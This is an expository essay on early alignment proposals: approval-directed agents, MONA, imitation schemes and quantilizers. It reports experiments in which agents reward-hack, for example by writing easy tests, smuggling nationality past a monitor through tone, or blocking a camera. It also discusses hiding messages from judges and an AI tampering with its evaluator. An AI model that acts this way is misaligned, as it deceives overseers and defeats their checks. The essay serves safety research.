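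Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn a neat but false theory of people, such as that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, and then kill its users because the theory ranks that action highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. He thought the real issue was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

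In a comment on the same essay, the researcher Ryan Carey distinguished between members of the group that Christiano had treated alike. Carey agreed that actions near typical human behavior are probably good enough if the AI samples from what humans do. But he warned that an AI that optimizes may still end up at a strange extreme, with catastrophic results.

Suppose Hugh would rate an unusual action 0.99, higher than any other, but would think of it on his own only once in a million times. An approval-directed agent would always take that action. An accurate imitator doesn't need to rank actions, and would take it only as often as Hugh thinks of it. The imitator is safer if Hugh has misunderstood the action, but it also gives up most of the good ideas that Hugh could recognize but wouldn't have had himself.

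In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argues that even a superintelligent agent doesn't have to choose actions by searching for the highest score on some simple function. Shah still expected economic pressure to favor goal-directed systems by default. In the discussion below the essay, Shah called imitation an unclear case, because a system that copies a person with goals is still acting on that person's goals.

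### A test of approval in 2025

A decade after Christiano's essay, Shah and others at Google DeepMind tested a training method with a similar aim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the two methods maximize different things:

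Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn it reward later, because later rewards don't count toward the current action. Chatbot developers also train on people's ratings of single responses, usually with a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

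Farquhar and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. They built three environments where hacking the reward takes more than one step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, and its measured score was high while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code, although both methods used the same rewards for each step.

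In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to convey it through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its decisions got much worse, while the MONA agent's did not. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this behavior, because the ordinary agent still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally *rewarded* mentioning it.

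The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the game. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recomputed the results for neural network agents from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

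These settings are deliberately simple, with known tricks, and the grid agent had an exact approval signal that no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced that signal with a learned model of approval. The best version still never hacked the reward, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of games, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

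How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and using the result as the approval score. The smuggling came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

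That rule can prevent an agent from learning good actions that its overseer mistakes for bad ones. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have rated it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for AI whose plans people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose failures developers could still mostly detect and fix.

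MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose an expert would earn an expected total reward of V(s) from situation s onward, and the approval for an action is the expected V of the situation it leads to. The expert's own choice then scores V(s). MONA picks the highest-scoring action at every step, so its choice always scores at least as much as the expert's, and its expected total reward is never lower than that of a perfect copy of the expert. But this is the *measured* reward, and part of the improvement could come from a trick that fits within one step.

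MONA does not prevent such tricks. In the programming task, an agent could look at its own tests and write code that prints the expected answers. An agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, which is the informed oversight problem again. Designers can make each step small enough to check, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that this might be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

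## Copying what the user would do: the mimicry proposals of 2015 to 2017

Christiano's approval-directed agent still searches for the action with the highest expected rating, which he found a little unsettling. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, he imagined an extreme case in which merely viewing the proposed action lets it take over the overseer's computer, including the approval signal. He thought safeguards would probably be enough, such as having the overseer listen to two AI systems argue for rival proposals before rating either. But he would have been more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

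A system that copies its user doesn't need to search for a high rating. Christiano argued against this idea, called mimicry, in one essay and tried to repair it in a second. Taylor and colleagues date the second essay to 19 September 2015 in their bibliography. The first is undated, but he probably wrote it shortly before, since the second responds to it. Both first appeared on Medium, and the Arbital index of the essays, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, dates from February 2016.

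### Operating the AI by remote control

The copycat in Arbital's *Against mimicry* is an AI that is supposed to do what its user would do in its situation. But a person is never in a warehouse robot's situation, so the instruction needs a more exact meaning. Christiano suggested imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but can only send commands that the AI could send, in the same format. A copycat robot sends its motors the commands it expects the user would send.

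The user may also know things that the AI doesn't. Christiano answered that the AI would predict the user's behavior from whatever sensor readings it has. This makes the task well defined but can produce odd results. Suppose the user watches through a window and stops the robot whenever somebody is standing behind a door, which happens 2% of the time, and the robot's sensors can't detect the person. A copycat that matches the user's behavior given its own readings will stop at random 2% of the time, so it will nearly always keep moving when somebody is there. A user who knew only what the robot knows might stop every time, to be careful. Designers could avoid this by showing the user only the robot's sensor readings during the demonstrations.

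Another early objection was that the user might be bad at the task. Control systems in 2015 already did things that a person steering a robot by hand would have found very difficult. Christiano thought the copycat could imitate a person helped by another AI, an idea he later developed into amplification.

Predicting how a person would solve a problem also seems more roundabout than solving it directly. Christiano replied that a predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods as tools. To predict a driver's route, for example, it could start with a route planner's suggestions and learn only how the driver departs from them.

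None of these objections worried him much. He was more worried about the problem that arises when a robot can't do exactly what the person does.

### The robot that learns to fail

A person is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Let p be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly:

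| Outcome | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% |
| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | 0% | p |
| The pile collapses | 5% | 1 − p |

Anyone who wants the blocks stacked wants p to be as high as possible. But Christiano argued that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should fail every time. He gave three examples.

The first is the probability that the robot and the human do the same thing. They can match only when both piles collapse, which has probability 0.05 × (1 − p), where p is the robot's chance of success. This is 5% if the robot always fails and 0.25% if it succeeds as often as the human, so a robot that maximizes this probability will always fail.

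The second measure is KL divergence. If the robot always fails, KL(robot, human) has a single term, ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. If p is even slightly above zero, the divergence is infinite, because the robot sometimes does what the human never does. So always failing scores better on this measure too.

Ordinary training lowers the reverse measure, KL(human, robot). Here it is infinite for every p, because the human often stacks the blocks quickly and the robot never does, so it can't be used to rank the options. Suppose instead that the robot, by luck, stacks the blocks quickly once in a thousand trials. The divergence is then 6.36 if the robot fails in all its other trials and 6.51 if it fails in only 5% of trials, so this measure also favors failure, though only slightly.

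Christiano's third example was the difficulty of telling the robot from the human, and here the answer depends on how one measures difficulty. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For any p up to 0.95, it is

½ × (0.95 + p + (0.95 − p)) = 0.95

A judge who sees one trial, and knows it is equally likely to come from the human or the robot, can identify the source correctly at most 97.5% of the time. This limit is the same whether the robot always fails or succeeds as reliably as the human. The judge's task gets easier only when p rises above 0.95, so this measure doesn't force the robot to fail.

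The problem returns if the judge is scored differently. Suppose the judge must state a probability, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The lowest possible average penalty is then 0.10 when the robot always fails and 0.035 when it fails 5% of the time. The judge is therefore more uncertain on average when the robot always fails, so a robot that learns by confusing this judge will learn to fail.

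Christiano's claim therefore holds for most of these measures, but not for total variation. Even total variation doesn't help much, because it gives the same score to a robot that stacks blocks and one that never does.

The example also undermines the safety claim. The designers want slow, successful stacking, which the person never does. Christiano concluded that nobody could guarantee that a realistic copycat "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want such a guarantee. The copycat's behavior depends on how it approximates an objective that it can't fully meet. Collapsed blocks are harmless, but a system with a similar gap in its abilities might copy how a pharmacist fills prescriptions without being able to spot a dangerous dose.

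The obvious response is to return to maximization. Designers could have the AI infer the person's goal and pursue it, or have somebody rate how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. Christiano considered this sensible, and the only response anyone really understood at the time. But he wanted to avoid the problems of maximization, so he thought it was worth trying to fix imitation directly.

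In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 post that proposed running many fast imitations of people, its author replied to *Against mimicry* by arguing that a good predictor will learn to do everything a human does that it is able to learn. On this view, wanting the predictor to find another way to solve the task is just wishing for more capable safe AI. This is a fair account of what imitation offers, but it leaves the block-stacking problem unsolved.

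### Choosing what to copy

One possible fix is to leave speed out of the comparison. The only outcomes are then stacked and collapsed, and the robot matches the human perfectly when p is 0.95. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed scoring imitators in roughly this way, with more weight on the aspects of behavior that matter.

In one of Taylor's examples, a person answers a question by writing down a number. The imitator predicts the average of the person's answers and how widely they vary, then draws a number from a bell curve with that average and spread. It copies only those two features of the person's answers.

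This measure can ignore details that matter. For example, a driver who meets an obstacle might pass it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The driver's average path goes straight through the obstacle, and a bell curve centered on that path makes a collision more likely than any other nearby result. Taylor suggested combining this kind of measure with one that scores how much probability the imitator gives to the person's actual behavior. Both can be proper scoring rules, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper.

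Taylor was unsure how safe any of this would be. Where an AI does a task differently from a human, it may be doing something dangerous, and the designers have to know which differences are harmless. That may be easier than writing down everything people care about, but the designers could still leave something out, which is also what makes an incomplete objective dangerous.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own repair was to have the human adapt to the machine. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* brings back Hugh, the human overseer, and Arthur, the AI that has to learn a task. It adds Eva, a second AI that tries to tell them apart. Each round of the game has three steps:

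1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which one is Hugh's.
3. Eva gains a point and Arthur loses one if the guess is right, and the reverse happens if it is wrong.

Hugh has to succeed at the task every time. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur. Arthur isn't told what the task is for, and just tries to make Eva mistake it for Hugh.

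In the block-stacking example, Eva can at first recognize Hugh by his speed. Hugh notices this and slows from three seconds to ten. Now Eva can recognize Arthur by its collapsed piles, since Hugh's never collapse, and Arthur can avoid this only by stacking the blocks. Arthur now does best at p = 1 under every measure in the original example. For instance, the probability that Hugh and Arthur do the same thing is p, and the total variation distance between them is 1 − p.

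The same reasoning works for any task if Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can easily recognize an Arthur that often fails. If Eva can't tell them apart, Arthur must be succeeding too.

The game may also end with Hugh or Arthur stuck. Eva then has a rule that attributes each way of doing the task to either Hugh (set H) or Arthur (set A). Hugh can't find a way in A, and Arthur can't find one in H.

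Christiano called what Arthur can learn in this way the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. It includes only tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving, although both can cross a room. Christiano hoped to build up from the intersection to Arthur's full ability by bootstrapping, but he was less sure that this would work here than for approval-directed agents.

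### Optimizing only for Eva's guess

The scheme appeals on safety grounds mainly because nobody rewards Arthur for results in the world. If Arthur were learning to trade, it would gain nothing from starting a panic, unlike a profit-maximizing program, and causing a crash would probably reveal that Arthur was acting, because Hugh wouldn't cause one. Only Hugh plans toward results, when he decides how to do the task. Operators could also block any action that Eva classifies as probably Arthur's.

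Playing the game for every decision would take far too much of Hugh's time, so the system would carry out most of Arthur's actions without it. Occasionally, either at random or because another AI flags a possible mistake, the system would pause before acting. Hugh would study the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, and could ask Eva how Arthur was likely to behave. He would then produce his own action, and Eva would guess which of the two was Arthur's. Arthur chooses every action as if it will be checked, so the rare checks give it the same incentive all the time.

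Hugh can only imitate Arthur if he understands how Eva tells them apart. He might learn this by trial and error, by inspecting Eva if it is transparent enough, or from Eva's explanations if it can explain its guesses. For difficult tasks, he would probably need AI assistants. Eva and Arthur also have to be roughly equal in ability, as experiments with similar training methods had shown.

*Just Imitate Humans?* suggested that the scheme might combine the worst of mimicry and maximization, or at least do no better than plain imitation. It also objected at first that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world in order to switch Eva off. It later withdrew this objection for existing systems, in which training only adjusts the imitator, and the imitator has no belief that the judge's output depends on events in the world. It left open whether future designs would also lack the incentive.

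This objection is stronger against the version for everyday use, where Arthur deliberately chooses actions to raise its expected score. Eva runs on a real computer, and if Arthur understood this, it could see tampering with the computer as a way to win. Christiano shows that Arthur has no reason to want money or stacked blocks for their own sake, but not that it will ignore the parts of the world that determine its score.

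### Learning from an expert's features

Meeting halfway builds on two existing methods. One is the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator produces, say, images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In meeting halfway, Arthur is the generator, Eva is the discriminator, and Hugh supplies the real examples. Those examples are fixed in the usual method, but Hugh changes his to make them easier to copy.

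The other is the apprenticeship learning of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Their 2004 paper starts with a designer who has an expert's demonstrations but doesn't know what reward the expert is pursuing. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead:

reward(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of situation s, and w lists their unknown weights. Let μ list the expected total of each feature when an agent follows a given policy. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ, so a learner with the same μ as the expert earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If the distance between their μs is at most ε, and w has length at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε.

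The algorithm finds such a policy in rounds. In each round, it looks for weights that score the expert above every policy found so far, then trains a new policy to score well under those weights and adds it to the list. When no weights score the expert much higher than every policy on the list, the learner has matched the expert closely.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano called the correspondence between apprenticeship learning and his scheme "essentially perfect". The search for weights corresponds to Eva's role, and training the new policy corresponds to Arthur's. The weights don't have to be the ones the expert cares about, because they only serve to tell the expert from the learner. The method is therefore a form of imitation, even though it uses rewards. It never does better than the expert, and it copies every quirk that shows up in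 the features.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes that the learner can optimize any weighting as well as the human can. Christiano used a video game to illustrate what can happen when this assumption fails. A designer wants an agent to play as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. Eva may then learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained on this rule will keep trying to collect stars, and may score very few points even if it could have matched the human's score.

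In meeting halfway, the human player looks at Eva's rule and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference. If score is one of the features, a low score will eventually identify the agent, so the agent will have a reason to play well. When the rule is a simple weighted sum, the player may be able to read the rule directly from the weights.

It is often harder than this, because the human and the agent may take quite different paths through the game, and the human may be unable to play like a machine. Christiano suggested that the human could direct an AI-controlled character with commands such as "move to point X". The human would still choose where to go, but the movements would look like the AI's.

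Eva also has to train against Arthur's earlier strategies. If it trains only against the latest one, the two can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely, with Eva losing each time. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by making each new set of weights distinguish the expert from all the earlier policies. Christiano expected stronger systems to need fewer rounds, because they could work out in advance where the game would end.

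He also thought that researchers already do something like this informally when they choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can copy. Spelling the process out let alignment researchers ask how it would work with much more capable AI and much scarcer human time.

### Robust human imitation

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues included "robust human imitation" as the second of eight problems on a MIRI research agenda. The problem was how to train systems to imitate people doing complex and difficult work. They arrived at it by extending another of the eight, in which an AI that notices it is unsure what people want can stop and consult a person. An imitator would in effect consult a person about everything, by predicting what that person would do.

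They argued that if a system optimized this objective correctly, the result would be no worse than if the trusted person had the AI's abilities. But they needed a measurable objective on which a better imitation always gets a better score. This is difficult because, in a task like block-stacking, a robot that always fails can score better than one that stacks the blocks.

Taylor and colleagues made the problem precise by describing a system that receives a question x in ordinary language and has to produce the kind of answer y that a particular person would give. The system has a large collection of that person's past answers, each paired with its question, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The researchers wanted a training method with a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually give good answers reliably.

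One candidate was adversarial training, in which a second system, B, tries to tell the first system's answers from the person's. This can fail if B is too weak. If B understands grammar but not content, for example, the first system learns to write grammatical sentences that may be wrong. Taylor raised the same doubt in a 2016 talk at EA Global, reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. An imitator that draws pictures and is smarter than its judge can do very unhuman things to a picture, as long as they are too subtle for the judge to detect. Taylor asked whether the judge therefore has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much, but nobody had an answer.

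Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares this approach with one it calls retrodiction. The imitator states a probability distribution over possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer. The two methods have opposite strengths:

| | Adversarial training | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator can't solve Sudoku puzzles, but the person always can | The judge checks the grids and notices | The score alone doesn't show that the imitator is failing |
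| The imitator could hide messages in its pictures | The judge can't see them | Hiding messages earns nothing |
| The person's behavior is easy to imitate | An efficient imitator can get a good score | The imitator may be unable to calculate the probabilities |

To illustrate the last row, suppose a person picks two large prime numbers at random and writes down only their product. A program can easily imitate this by choosing primes and multiplying them. But to calculate how likely it was to write the person's number, the program would have to factor that number, which can be far harder than multiplying.

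The variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate examples like its training data, has a similar restriction. Taylor and colleagues considered this model particularly promising, but noted that it can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, in which the system can work backward from an answer to the steps that produced it. They didn't know which tasks met this condition, or whether extra information could make other tasks meet it.

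They also considered inferring a person's reward from their behavior, a method that had already produced helicopter controllers as good as human pilots. But they doubted it would scale safely, because it treats people as optimizing a reward, when people are often irrational, badly informed, incompetent or immoral.

### The cost of copying a person

Taylor and colleagues feared that even a sound method for training a system to imitate an engineer might require too much computation. Imitating a person can be harder than doing the same task directly. For example, a program can multiply two ten-digit numbers without modeling people at all, but to imitate a person multiplying them by hand, it would also have to model where they tend to forget a carry, how soon they get tired, and when they give up.

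MIRI was blunter when it announced the agenda on 27 July 2016, writing that strict imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable". It treated imitation as one extreme and mostly independent pursuit of a goal as the other. Both were useful to study because they simplified the problem, but a practical system would probably fall between them.

Christiano had reached a similar diagnosis but was less discouraged by it. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he rejected the common complaint that imitation can't go beyond human ability, arguing that the people giving demonstrations can use AI themselves. He thought the key problem was that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. But researchers were already working on this problem, and he didn't expect it to become radically harder as AI improved. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he wrote that the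 trouble with scaling up such methods is that they may stop working and developers may replace them, not that they will become dangerous.

A safe method protects no one if developers abandon it, and commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* argued about this problem at length in 2019. One pointed out that an AI with a goal can model people in only the detail its goal requires, while an imitator has to learn everything about them, including biases and stray memories irrelevant to the task. Developers might therefore be able to build a dangerous goal-directed AI before an imitator accurate enough to be safe. The commenter noted that AI trained to pursue rewards had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did.

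The post's author replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. To choose well, a goal-directed AI also has to predict what people would do in situations that never arise. An AI trying to take over the world would need a good model of human strategic thinking in particular, so he thought such an AI would be about as hard to build as the imitator. He agreed that pursuing the goal takes far less data than imitation for a task like chess, which doesn't involve people.

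Their disagreement depends on how much an AI has to understand about people before it becomes dangerous. If a rough model is enough, an AI will become dangerous before it can imitate people well. Neither had a way to measure how much understanding is enough, and the answer could differ from one kind of danger to another.

### Where the work stood in 2017

MIRI had planned to spend about half its research time on the new agenda. In 2017 Taylor, who led the project, published a personal account of why it had stalled, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems"). Progress had been slow on all eight problems. Taylor's only concrete ideas had been about how an AI can detect its own uncertainty, and in retrospect even those looked like a dead end. The account reports no result on imitation.

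Taylor thought the main reason was the difficulty of the problems. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, based on a flawed existing method and a vague intuition that something better was possible. In earlier MIRI work on the theory of reasoning, researchers had started with a strong feeling that a solution existed and a rough idea of what it would look like. For most of the new problems, it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. Taylor had come to believe that some of the central problems were philosophically confused, and that writing down current ideas mathematically would therefore fail.

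Progress was also slow because Taylor preferred theory to experiments, and these problems didn't lend themselves to pure theory. Taylor admitted to working mostly on other projects that seemed more rewarding while officially leading this one. Because hardly anyone had spent much time on robust imitation, the slow progress is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Taylor still recommended the agenda to newcomers as a list of problems to think about.

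## Sampling from the better part of what a human might do: quantilizers

A perfect imitator is only as good at a task as the person it copies. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to do somewhat better while keeping much of the safety of imitation. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they meet its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution describes what a human trader would do and q is 10%, the agent picks at random from the most profitable tenth of the trader's ideas.

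Taylor also proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what the person would cause, even if the objective leaves out something nobody thought of.

### Advice from a lucky human

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described a similar idea in *The AI, the best human advisor*, posted by July 2015. A sealed box holds an AI and a whole brain emulation of a human adviser. One message comes out, and nobody outside knows which of the two wrote it. The owners want advice that will earn them $10 million within a year. Armstrong supposes that the emulation has a 0.1% chance of giving such advice after three weeks of subjective time to think, while the AI could do it almost every time.

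This AI tries to leave no evidence that anybody switched it on, so by default it would send whatever the emulation would have sent. Armstrong's trick is to have the AI ignore the evidence that its owners got rich. It can then look for a message that would make them rich, as long as the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of sending it. A sensible person with three weeks to think is very unlikely to write a message that starts a world takeover, so the AI can't send one either.

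A commenter pointed out that lowering the percentage increases both power and risk. The advice can be better, but it can also make the owners rich by causing a market crash or a civil war.

### Burritos

Taylor worked on a related problem in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. A system studies files that describe human-made burritos atom by atom, learns a distribution b over possible burritos, and then has to make one with a nanofactory, a machine that assembles objects from individual atoms. The nanofactory can't make every burrito. The obvious method, sampling from b and keeping only the burritos the nanofactory can make, could be disastrous. If the only ones it can make contain hostile nanomachines, the system will make one of those, however improbable they were under b.

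Taylor measured the danger in "bits of unnaturalness". If the system samples from a new distribution f, its unnaturalness is

log₂ of the largest value of f(x) / b(x) over all burritos x

For example, if the burritos that the machine can make have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under b, sampling only from those has about 10 bits of unnaturalness. With k bits, no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely as it was under b, so if a cost function is never negative, the expected cost is also at most 2^k times what it was under b.

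The measure depends on what the examples happen to have in common. Armstrong imagined that all the example burritos have the same level of radioactivity. The learned distribution might then rule out normal burritos with a different level, while still giving some probability to burritos that contain metal, and so to nanomachines. Taylor also worried that any new cooking method would make burritos that the old methods were unlikely to make, so a strict limit could stop the system from making anything.

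### The bound

Taylor's quantilizer gets the best result it can within a set limit on unnaturalness. *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, dates Taylor's first post about it to 28 September 2015. Taylor then wrote the paper MIRI announced that November.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The agent sorts the actions by their score on the objective and goes down the list until their combined probability reaches q. It then picks among these actions with probabilities

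Q(a) = D(a) / q for actions in the top fraction
Q(a) = 0 for all other actions

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to one. If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets whatever probability is left.

At q = 1, the agent keeps every action, so it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, the agent behaves more like a maximizer that considers only actions the human has some chance of taking.

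The top fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions. A clever system couldn't fill the top 10% with thousands of versions of the same dangerous plan, because those versions would have to share the small probability that a person would choose that plan.

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the objective leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. The proof has two steps:

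1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q. Actions in the top fraction have exactly this probability, and all others have less.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions. Since c(a) is never negative, the inequality still holds:

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the human's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the human's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

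The proof assumes nothing else about c, so the designers don't have to know what their objective is missing. But the guarantee depends on how safe the human baseline is. If the human has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause it every time.

### A thousand trading plans

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, with profits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The most profitable plan also causes a market crash that costs other people 1,000, which the objective doesn't count. The numbers are invented:

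| Agent | Average profit | Expected cost of a crash | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, q = 1 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of causing the crash. This is 10 times the human's chance, the most the bound allows. Reducing q to 0.01 adds only 45 to the average profit but 90 to the expected cost. The best q here is 0.045, which gives an expected net profit of about 956.

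The designers couldn't calculate that figure without knowing what the crash costs. But if they can estimate k, the average hidden harm from the human's own behavior, they can choose q to maximize the guaranteed result:

average score of the top fraction − k/q

If q is too high, the quantilizer samples from too many mediocre plans, but if q is too low, the penalty k/q exceeds any benefit the better plans can provide.

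### Why a designer can't improve on this in general

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible for an agent whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the human's for *every* nonnegative cost function. Such an agent can't take any action a with probability greater than D(a)/q. If it did, its expected cost would exceed the limit under a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others.

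The highest-scoring agent within these limits is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as they allow, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

Designers who know more about the hidden costs can sometimes do better. In the trading example, they could leave out the first plan and choose from the next 100. The average profit would fall only from 950.5 to 949.5, and the crash would never happen. But this wouldn't help if the crash plan ranked fiftieth, and the guarantee has to cover that case too.

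A common alternative is to add a bonus to the objective for resembling the demonstrations, then take the action with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this method has no such guarantee. The agent still settles on a single action. If a human would take that action once in 1,000 times, the agent makes it 1,000 times as likely, and the expected hidden cost from that action grows by the same factor.

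### Taking the best of n samples

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n samples from a model of the human and take the one with the highest score. The agent can choose an action a only if it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a). The same proof then shows that the expected cost is at most n times the human's.

In the trading example, the expected cost of the crash is about 10 for the best of 10 samples, 95 for the best of 100 and 632 for the best of 1,000. The best of 10 earns an average profit of about 910, less than the 950.5 earned by a 0.1-quantilizer with almost the same expected cost, because all 10 samples are sometimes mediocre.

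A designer can get closer to a true quantilizer by scoring a large batch of samples to find the cutoff, then sampling until one beats it, which takes 1/q attempts on average. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this gains little for the number of samples required. Sampling from the top millionth takes about a million samples and provides only 20 bits of optimization, since 2^20 is about a million. Jermyn doubts that this could compete with training a larger model for longer.

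If sampling is too slow, the agent could search for good actions while playing a game like Christiano's, in which a judge tries to distinguish it from the human. The judge bets, at odds that depend on q, that an action came from the agent. If the agent takes some action far too often, a good judge can win money by betting that the agent took it. But the judge provides no protection against such an action if it can't recognize it.

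### Harm across many decisions

The bound applies to a single choice, and quantilizing each of many choices separately can multiply the risk. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent plays two games. In each game, it says a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so if all the hidden harm comes from these pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. If the agent instead quantilizes the two games together, it picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up an eighth of all pairs, so the same hidden harm makes its expected harm only 8 times that of the base distribution.

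With ten separate decisions at q = 0.1, the limit rises to 10^10 times the human's expected cost. The agent can avoid this by choosing a whole sequence of actions at once, but then it has to spread its optimization over all of them. If it makes 100 decisions and the overall limit is 100 times the human's expected cost, it can make each choice, on average, only about 1.05 times as likely as it would be for the human, which is hardly different from imitation.

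Separate choices are much safer if the harm from each simply adds up. In the two-game example, the total harm would be at most 8 times the base harm. But harm doesn't always work this way. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where a human would be equally likely to do either. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes, or nearly two years, runs the record as a program.

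The AI could write the code of a hostile AI this way. Each trade would look ordinary, since a human would make the same trade half the time. But the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

The scenario is contrived, and Taylor thought that quantilizing each decision separately was usually harmless. The difficulty was finding an assumption that allows the usual case but rules out this one. The burrito machine has a similar problem, because many burritos together could reveal the distribution they came from, and that distribution could contain a dangerous message.

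*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Kosoy assumed a kind of independence between costs and found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption fails in the share-trading example, where all the harm depends on how the trades combine.

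### When ordinary actions have large effects

Even an ordinary action can have a high expected harm. Making one burrito could change history for the worse through a long, unpredictable chain of events. It could just as easily change history for the better, so for a human the two possibilities roughly cancel. A quantilizer could upset this balance if its objective happened to favor the harmful half of the possible burritos, because a single bit of unnaturalness would be enough to remove all the beneficial ones.

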